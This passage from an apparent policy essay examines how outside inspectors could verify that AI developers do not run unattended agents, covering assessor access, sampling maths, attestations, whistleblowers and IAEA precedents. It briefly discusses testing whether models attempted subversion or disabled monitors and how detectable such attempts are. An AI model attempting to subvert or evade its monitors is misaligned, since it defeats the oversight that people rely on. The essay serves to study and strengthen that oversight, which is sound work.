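The November terms improve on the summer pilot by letting Apollo and Transluce tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. A tool-only law should let inspectors do the same. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring complaints to it.

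Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be much more damaging under a tool-only rule, because an inspector would be most likely to find the best agents running on those models.

### A negative claim about internal use

Apollo will assess four claims: that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" (in the wording Zvi quotes), that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Assessing the first is the closest anyone has come to testing a negative claim about internal use.

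For the first stage of the work, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected models, training data, test results, records of its interventions during training, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will also see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged, which bear most directly on internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists code, the reasoning and rewards from training runs, and permission to question unfinished versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable.

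The claim about detectability matters as much as the claim about internal use. Suppose models attempted subversion three times, and a monitor had a 10 percent chance of detecting each attempt. The chance of a clean record would be 0.9³, or 73 percent, so a clean record would be weak evidence that no attempts had occurred. If the monitor had a 90 percent chance each time, a clean record would occur only once in a thousand cases. Apollo's results on the other claims will help readers judge how strongly an absence of flagged incidents suggests an absence of attempts.

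A verifier could similarly pair the claim that no model ran unattended during internal use with the claim that an unattended run would have left a record the inspectors could find. To test the second claim, the verifier could have a trusted engineer run an unregistered agent overnight without telling the inspectors, and see whether they notice it.

But Apollo's assessment won't test whether agents are absent. An agent that works through forty bugs overnight as instructed subverts nothing, so the claim it assesses would still be true if thirty thousand of them ran every night. The claim would be false if a single lawful chat assistant tried to disable its monitor. Apollo will also examine only agreed models over agreed periods, so it could miss an undeclared model entirely.

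EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, thought OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

The restriction on publishing employees' statements would be the most troublesome part for a verifier. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

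Suppose an engineer tells an inspector over lunch that another team leaves a coding model running overnight. Under a similar arrangement, the inspector could publish this if she found the session in the logs. If the logs were missing, she would have to ask the company to confirm its own violation, which would reveal that someone had told her. If the company refused, the public would learn only that it had refused to confirm something.

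There is a reasonable case for some such rule, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumor among its staff. But an inspector could deal with this by publishing only what she had corroborated, without giving the company any say over it, and passing the rest to the regulator in confidence.

### Employee-level access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12 to embed outside evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would match him and spoke of "employee-like access". People began disputing whether OpenAI had done so as soon as it announced the November agreements.

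Critics say the assessors would have little in common with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

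OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which called for independent assessments but not employee-level access.

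The critics are right about the wording of the September pledge. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and speaks well of it, says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." The better defense of OpenAI is that an assessor studying a fixed set of alignment tests doesn't need to read everyone's messages. But an inspector looking for undeclared agents needs at least the right to read them, because she can't know in advance which conversation mentions the agents.

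Zvi welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under a tool-only rule, inspectors' only task would be to check whether the developer does what it committed to do.

METR suggested a more useful standard in October. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would normally have. But employees at a large company can't see everything, and a payroll clerk's access may be very different from a security engineer's. A tool-only law should therefore specify which kind of employee's access inspectors get. The people who investigate break-ins would be a good model, since they can usually search logs across the whole company.

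Anthropic's promise is harder to judge. On September 18, the company chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to speak directly to staff and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. That is closer to what a verifier would need than anything in OpenAI's agreements. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were still being worked out, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

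### Who pays the inspectors

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement. They wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic had already agreed in December 2025 to run a joint business group. That agreement is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on commercial business.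 Even if Anthropic never tied a payment to a finding, Accenture would have a reason to stay on good terms with a partner whose products it helps sell.

The letter would still let a company pay its evaluator a fixed fee. A fixed fee keeps payment from depending on the findings, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still feel pressure to please the company. Anthropic can respond that its arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to appoint more evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. Several evaluators could catch one another's omissions, but only if they could examine the same things.

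Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of these problems. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

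An unpaid evaluator also depends on the company for access to unreleased models, which matters more to it than a fee would. METR (2026) disclosed in June that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR later let Anthropic review and edit the summary of an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, which would be a serious loss for an organization whose work is studying such models.

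The NRC's arrangement deals with both forms of dependence. Plant owners pay fees to the government, the government pays the inspectors, and an owner can't turn an inspector away because it disliked her last report. A tool-only law could do much the same. The developer could still object to a particular inspector, such as one about to join a competitor, but the verifier would decide.

### How many teams to inspect

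Suppose an AI developer has 200 teams, and four of them secretly use agents. Inspectors choose *n* teams at random and examine each one thoroughly enough to find any agents. The chance of finding at least one of the four is:

P = 1 − C(196, n) ÷ C(200, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If the inspectors visit 20 teams, the first of the four has a 180 in 200 chance of not being chosen. If it escapes, the next has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that all four escape is:

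(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.65

Suppose a developer has 200 teams and four of them use autonomous agents. Inspecting 20 teams chosen at random has a 35 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. Inspecting 100 raises the chance to 94 percent. If only one team uses agents, inspecting 100 teams has a 50 percent chance of finding it.

These figures assume that a team can't hide its agents once the inspectors have chosen it. With a day's warning, a team might shut the agents down, delete the scripts and have an engineer pretend to be working. The table shows how the figures change if hiding sometimes works.

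| Chance that a chosen team hides its agents | 20 teams inspected | 100 teams inspected | All 200 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 94% | 100% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% | 34% |

If teams warned of an inspection can hide their agents nine times out of ten, inspecting the entire company works no better than inspecting 20 teams without warning. Shortening the notice could therefore help as much as hiring ten times as many inspectors.

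Inspecting every team would take a manageable number of people. If examining one team takes two inspectors two days, 100 teams would take 400 person-days. Six people, the size of Apollo's group, could finish in a little over three months. Two people with the three weeks that METR and Redwood had could inspect about eight teams and would have a 15 percent chance of finding one of the four.

Inspectors could also spread the work out by visiting 20 teams a month. They should draw from all 200 teams every month, even though they will sometimes visit the same team twice. If they instead visited 20 different teams each month until they had seen 100, a developer that knew they wouldn't return to a team could move its agents there the next day. Seven monthly draws from all 200 teams would give about a 95 percent chance of finding agents, if the same number of teams kept using them.

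### Access, notice and freedom of choice

The calculation fails if the developer can influence which teams are drawn. If the developer supplies a list of 150 teams that leaves out the four with agents, inspectors will find no agents even if they visit all 150. OpenAI's approved lists of employees may be harmless in a study of alignment tests, but under a tool-only rule they would let the developer choose the sample. The verifier should make its own list of teams, including contractors, from payroll and login records. It should also draw the sample itself and keep the selection secret until the inspectors reach the team.

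Inspectors need enough access to justify the assumption that inspecting a team will expose its agents. They would need to search the team's records, look at live sessions and check which accounts can call models, without waiting for the developer to approve each request. The arrangement could not include an exception like OpenAI's for security risks and intellectual property, because a hidden agent would almost certainly be working on something confidential.

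Developers have a legitimate fear that inspectors will take secrets to competitors. The summer pilot suggests a good answer, since OpenAI kept the evaluators' devices on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. These measures restrict what an inspector can take away rather than what she can see. Escorts are less suitable because they have to know where the inspector is going and can warn the people there.

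Inspectors have to give less notice of an inspection than the time it takes to hide an agent, which may be minutes. A resident inspector with a login could start copying a team's records before anyone knew she had chosen that team, and walk to the team's desks while the copy was running. If the team then shut down its agents, the shutdown would also leave a record.

The inspectors would also have to preserve their evidence after finding an undeclared agent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed, but a developer could use it to remove an undeclared agent and then describe the finding as out of date. The inspectors should therefore have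 a complete copy of the records before they tell the developer what they have found.

Random inspections would still be unlikely to catch a single engineer who runs one agent from home on a rented server. Even if inspectors chose her team, they would find nothing unusual on its computers or on her colleagues' screens.

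## Using attestations, interviews and whistleblowers

An engineer who secretly runs an agent from home knows what she did, and the colleague who reviewed her fixes may know too. A verifier can ask them to sign a statement, question them in private, or give them a safe way to volunteer what they know. Baker and colleagues treat such checks as a separate layer of verification, which relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people. It needs no new technology and could start at short notice. They call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

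### What employees would sign

An employee attestation is a signed statement by a named employee that the prohibited use is not taking place. The developer already makes that claim in its declaration, but a company can only be fined if the claim is false. Attestations add a possible prison sentence for any employee who signs a false one.

The difficulty in drafting one is deciding how much the signer has to know. If the head of a group had to guarantee that nobody in it ran an agent, she would be liable for a script that an engineer had hidden from her, and sensible people would refuse to sign. If she had to state only what she knew, her safest course would be to avoid finding out. The attestation should therefore also say what she did to check. An imaginary one might read:

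> I am the head of developer tools, and these statements cover the three months to June 30. (1) I know of no case, in my group or elsewhere in the company, in which an AI model took more than ten actions without a person's approval, apart from registered exempt uses. I know of no plan for one. (2) Before signing, I compared the accounts through which models act in my group with our declaration. I also asked each of the 14 people who report to me whether they could make statement 1, and I attach the two exceptions they reported. (3) I have read the rule, and I know how to contact the verifier without telling my employer. Nobody has pressed me to sign. I understand that knowingly signing a false statement is a crime.

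The chief executive should sign an attestation for the whole company. The verifier should choose the other signers, starting with people whose jobs would make them likely to notice agents, such as whoever runs the model servers, issues access keys or pays for rented chips. A few engineers drawn at random would be worth adding, because a manager may sincerely but wrongly believe that her team reads every command before approving it.

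Signing attestations every three months would match the schedule of the summaries that state laws already require. It would also make anyone who had signed a false statement decide each quarter whether to sign another. Employees should sign again when they leave, since they no longer need a promotion, though many will still own shares. The verifier should know whom the company asked to sign, so the company can't quietly replace a reluctant signer with a more agreeable one.

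### Five signatures from different divisions

Scher's proposal for an international ban on certain AI research includes attestations. Organizations likely to do such research would periodically submit statements from several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions, that no such research was under way or planned. Members of a single team may have the same boss and be hiding the same project, so choosing employees from different divisions makes a coordinated lie harder, though some may not know about the research.

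However, a developer can choose signers who don't know about its agents. If four of its 200 teams run agents, it can pick five signers from the other 196, and all of them will truthfully say they know of none. Even if the verifier drew five teams at random, it would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the four.

Scher considers attestations cheap but expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A government with a secret project could order people to sign. But he describes the established AI developers as generally law-abiding, and attestations should work better on them. A manager who had let one team run agents because nobody objected would have to stop the use, register it or sign a false statement.

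### Personal liability under Sarbanes-Oxley

Scher's model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, for each quarterly and annual report, that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Section 906 requires a second certification, under which an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act was willful.

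Executives who have signed their company's accounts can't easily claim that another department was responsible for them. Many ask the managers below them to sign internal certifications, which puts the question to people who know the answer. If the head of an AI developer faced prison over hidden agents, they would probably ask their managers for similar certifications.

Executives who sign false attestations can be hard to convict. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors may find it just as hard to prove that the head of an AI developer knew what one team's scripts were doing.

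Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often improved their reported profits through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The change can't be credited to certification alone, because the act contained many other reforms and regulators were watching more closely after Enron. Still, developers might make a similar switch under a tool-only rule. A manager who has to swear that no model took more than ten actions between approvals has a reason to stop the agents, but also to have models write longer scripts that count as one action.

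### Interviews

The company's lawyers can help an employee word an attestation, but they can't prepare her for every follow-up question in an interview. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale argued for interviews when she criticized OpenAI's limits on its assessors, telling NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

A verifier would do better to choose interviewees by what they are likely to have seen than to choose them at random. Good candidates include the engineers on call at night and the reviewers of a suspicious code change. Suppose 50 of a developer's 5,000 engineers know about a forbidden agent. If the verifier interviews 100 engineers at random, it has a 64 percent chance of speaking to at least one who knows. If only five know, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

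A developer could also lie about who does what. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the staff list against publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require. If the company uses impostors or hides employees, it has another secret to keep, and anyone it sends to an interview could reveal it.

Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. But it also lets representatives of the inspected state sit in, and an interview at an AI developer would be nearly worthless with a manager in the room. The employee could bring her own lawyer instead. The law should forbid the company from asking her afterward what she said, but allow her to complain if the inspector pried into trade secrets. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of topics agreed in advance to keep such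 complaints rare.

The best interview questions have definite answers. If a bug fix was merged at 3 a.m., for example, the inspector could separately ask the engineer, two teammates and their manager who fixed the bug and what time they went home. Honest people forget dates and disagree about details, so small differences mean little, but four accounts in the same words suggest rehearsal. The inspector can use larger disagreements to decide which logs to examine. She should also ask some questions whose answers she already knows, and finish all four interviews in one afternoon, before the four can discuss their answers.

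Employees can also expose a false declaration without knowing of any violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them check the parts that cover their own work. In a low-tech version, the company loads the declaration onto a single computer, and the employee reads it while a representative of each side sits in the room, unable to see the screen. Someone who maintains the Oregon servers in the imaginary declaration might read that the coding assistant uses 900 chips there and know that the real number is closer to 1,400.

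Polygraph tests would add little. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The 2003 National Research Council review he cites gives the example of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees.

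Scher thinks even a weak signal from lie detection could help investigators decide where to look next, and suggests sponsoring research to improve it. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detection because it could be abused. Their caution seems right for a domestic tool-only rule, where a violation may be as minor as leaving a program to fix bugs overnight.

### What would make someone report

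Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting covert projects. A regulator checking a company under domestic law can't use spies, so it would depend more heavily on whistleblowers.

Employees can only report violations they recognize. Leaving a model to work overnight was normal practice before the rule, so many people who saw it afterward might not see it as a violation. Scher recommends training researchers in the rules, the penalties and the ways to report, which would cost little and would also make attestations more meaningful. He adds that an order from the top can help. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter, and the replies ran to about 700 pages.

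A whistleblower needs a way to report without her employer watching. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or who works under a camera. They suggest that the company regularly send its relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. If they all go, and all stay equally long, the company can't tell who reported something. The verifier could also interview employees during these visits.

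Money can offset some of the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects as a result of their information. According to Scher, it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues put the awards for 2023 alone at $600 million. Because rewards could encourage false accusations, they suggest paying only when the verifier can independently confirm an allegation.

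Current protections for people who report on AI developers are narrower. In the table below, only the SEC program offers a reward.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Would it cover an overnight agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC program | Employees who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Only if the company had deceived investors about it |
| California, SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of the act | Only if the developer had broken a promise in its safety framework, or the agent posed such a danger |
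| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of violations through work | Violations of the AI Act, among other laws | Only if running it violated the AI Act |

The protection in SB 53 covers only employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk, so it would exclude most of the people a verifier needs, such as an ordinary engineer who notices a colleague's agent. California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation to the government. If the state passed a tool-only rule, the labor law would also protect an engineer who reported a suspected breach of it.

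A whistleblower still wouldn't get paid, and applying the SEC's percentages to California's AI fines would not help much. At those rates, she would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a $1 million fine, the most the state can charge for one violation of SB 53. An engineer with valuable shares in her company could lose far more by reporting it. A tool-only law would need much larger fines, or a minimum reward that didn't depend on them.

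Some companies also have their own whistleblowing policies. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith. According to its background note on the policy, the company introduced an anonymous hotline in April 2024 and acknowledges employees' right to report to government agencies. AIWI, which presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading developer. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no such policy. But a company can rewrite its policy, and it investigates its own compliance.

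### How many people know

If each of *n* employees who know about a violation has a probability *r* of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI developers. If it is 1 percent, a secret shared by five people has a 5 percent chance of coming out within a year, and one shared by 50 has a 40 percent chance. With 1,000 people, a report is almost certain. The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence.

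| People who know | Each reports with probability 1% | Each reports with probability 0.1% | Half the time, everyone is too afraid; otherwise 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 50% |

Employees at one company hear the same rumors and see what happens to the same colleagues, so fear may silence all of them together. The last column assumes a 50 percent chance that this has happened. If it hasn't, each person reports with a probability of 2 percent, which keeps the average at 1 percent. A secret known to five people is about as safe as before, but the chance of a report never rises above 50 percent, however many people know. Large numbers of witnesses therefore protect the public only if the company can't intimidate them all at once.

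People may also keep quiet because they assume somebody else will report, which would lower *r* as the group grew. But company-wide use involves people who weren't chosen for their discretion. Running 30,000 agents takes staff to maintain the platform, read the alerts and pay the bills, and some of them will leave each year for other companies. If each of those 1,000 people has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting in a given year, the secret is more likely than not to come out that year.

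Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a violation that few people know about. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could involve only a few well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance. Five loyal friends who had rehearsed their answers might each have a 0.1 percent chance of reporting in a given year, so the chance that at least one did would be about 0.5 percent. Interviews could help, because they force people who would never volunteer information to choose between telling the truth and lying. The verifier would first have to identify the five, but if a direct question raised each person's chance of disclosure to 20 percent, questioning them all would give a 67 percent chance that at least one revealed the agent.

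Some employees are willing to put their names to safety concerns. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom the company had just fired, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is easier than reporting a teammate alone.

Automation reduces the number of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on several well-known models, including 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the counts leave out people such as data center staff. If each of the 287 GPT-4 contributors had a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret within a year, it would have had a 94 percent chance of coming out in that time. If agents had done most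 of the work and only 20 people had known, the chance would have been 18 percent. This is a particular problem for a tool-only rule, because a developer that relies more heavily on banned agents may need fewer people.

Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data center workers and overseers of the AI systems. They also mention the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but then somebody at the company would know.

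### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety. The news gave OpenAI's employees a reason to think carefully before talking to outsiders.

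The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking secrets about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher then at Redwood Research. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

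All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes their posts, in which they say they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and replied that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

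Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. Balesni wrote in a post that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

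OpenAI answered on October 9 in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what the breach was. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI's remaining employees may not know either, so they have to guess what would happen to them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang warned staff that they "could be next, without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both are parties to the dispute, and no independent survey has tested their claim. But if they are right, the dismissals have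 had the effect shown in the last column of the table, where one event silences everyone at once.

OpenAI's policy offered employees less protection than its general promises suggest. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) reports that the policy allows employees to go to regulators, police or legislators without telling the company, but also lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information as possible misconduct. METR and Redwood are private organizations, so OpenAI could fire a researcher for telling them something she could be protected for telling a state attorney general.

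*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI on October 29 to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter also shows how outsiders can miss warnings that stay inside a company. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August.

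Under a tool-only rule, the law would have to treat outside assessors like government agencies, so that employees who reported unattended agents to them would be protected. It should also specify which subjects employees must keep confidential. Anthropic has tried this in its agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access". According to the Journal, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can check such a list before they speak, and it would leave them free to say that a model worked all night without approval, since that reveals nothing about the model's design.

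The law should also require the company to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who has spoken to the verifier, and to prove that the conversation was not a reason for the dismissal. It should bar the company from searching employees' phones for contacts with the verifier. OpenAI's terms for Apollo would be unsuitable, because they include the company in conversations with employees it hasn't approved. Routine visits to the verifier's office would be safer, because employees wouldn't need Signal and their phones wouldn't show which of them had reported something.

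## Combining the evidence into a finding

Suppose a verifier has spent a year at an AI developer. It has counted the chips, rerun samples of the declared work, traced code changes, visited teams unannounced and questioned employees in private, and it has found no forbidden agents. To use its published finding, readers need to know how likely the verifier was to find a violation if there was one, because a verifier that had checked nothing could also truthfully report that it found none.

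### The burden of proving absence

To prove that it had no working agents, a developer would need evidence about every team, computer and account, whereas it could prove that it had one with a quick demonstration. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They note that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Likewise, a company can give a credible account of what one team does, but would struggle to show that no other team is doing something else.

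One log of an unregistered agent would show that the developer runs agents internally, but even a million clean logs wouldn't rule it out, because a dishonest developer would need to hide only the one place where its agents run. An honest developer may therefore disclose many secrets and still remain under suspicion.

Harack and colleagues describe three methods that verifiers can use together. Verifiers start from declarations, which make a limited number of concrete claims. They look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations. They also account for a finite resource, such as computing power, so that each declared use they confirm leaves less for undeclared uses. This last method is the weakest against agents, which may need too few chips to be noticeable in the computing power left unaccounted for.

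### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has faced this problem for decades. Before 1991, its inspectors concentrated on the material states declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment program, partly at a research center they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

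The IAEA now asks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. It checks correctness by comparing the state's accounts with what inspectors find, and completeness by looking at everything it knows about the state, including satellite images and traces of material on surfaces. To conclude that they are, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities" (IAEA, 2025).

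The IAEA words its conclusion according to how much it could check. These were its conclusions for 2024 for the 182 states with comprehensive agreements:

| What the IAEA could check | Conclusion | States |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Additional Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
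| No Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Very little, under an old protocol for states with hardly any nuclear material | None | 15 |

The old protocol suspends the state's duty to file an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it, so the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states still under that protocol. The strongest conclusion takes time to reach. In a 2026 statement to the agency's Board, the EU noted that 75 states had it and 63 more were still under evaluation.

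One weakness of this system is that its strongest conclusion sounds more certain than the evidence allows. The agency reports that all material remained in peaceful use, although its evidence is that it found no sign of undeclared material. It doesn't publish the probability that it missed something.

The IAEA has missed undeclared activity for long periods. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s, about twenty years earlier. The IAEA's director general said that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the sites and had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers.

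The agency can also lose the ability to reach a conclusion. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that until Iran applies it again, the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. By November 2026, the agency could no longer confirm even that the declared material remained in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

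### Which parts would work for software

A verifier of AI developers could copy the IAEA's separation of declared from undeclared activity, its evaluation of a state as a whole, and its willingness to draw no conclusion. It could also copy the agency's "timeliness goals", which set how often and how intensively inspectors must check before they can give assurance (IAEA, 2025). For a tool-only rule, a goal might be to discover a large group of agents within a month.

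Other parts of the system depend on uranium being a physical substance. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which it had verified 432.9. Removing uranium from a store leaves less behind, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Uranium also leaves particles on surfaces, while a deleted script may leave no trace outside the logs.

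Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because inspectors can count them. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is running a tool or an agent, whereas uranium enriched to 90 percent is suspicious wherever they find it.

### What three clean results are worth

Suppose that before any checks, the chance that a developer is breaking the rule is 20 percent. The verifier has three checks, which would catch 35, 40 and 50 percent of violations. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

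Imagine 1,000 such developers, 200 of them violators. If the checks are independent, the first misses 130 of the 200, the second misses 78 of those, and the third misses 39. The other 800 developers also have clean results. So 39 of the 839 developers with three clean results are violators, or about 5 percent. In general:

P(violation, given clean results) = *vm* ÷ (*vm* + 1 − *v*)

Here *v* is the chance of a violation before any checks, and *m* is the chance that every check misses a violation. In the example, *m* is 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.195.

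Now suppose that the other two checks miss every violator the best check misses. The best check catches 100 violators, and the other two catch no additional ones. That leaves 100 violators among the 900 developers with clean results, or about 11 percent.

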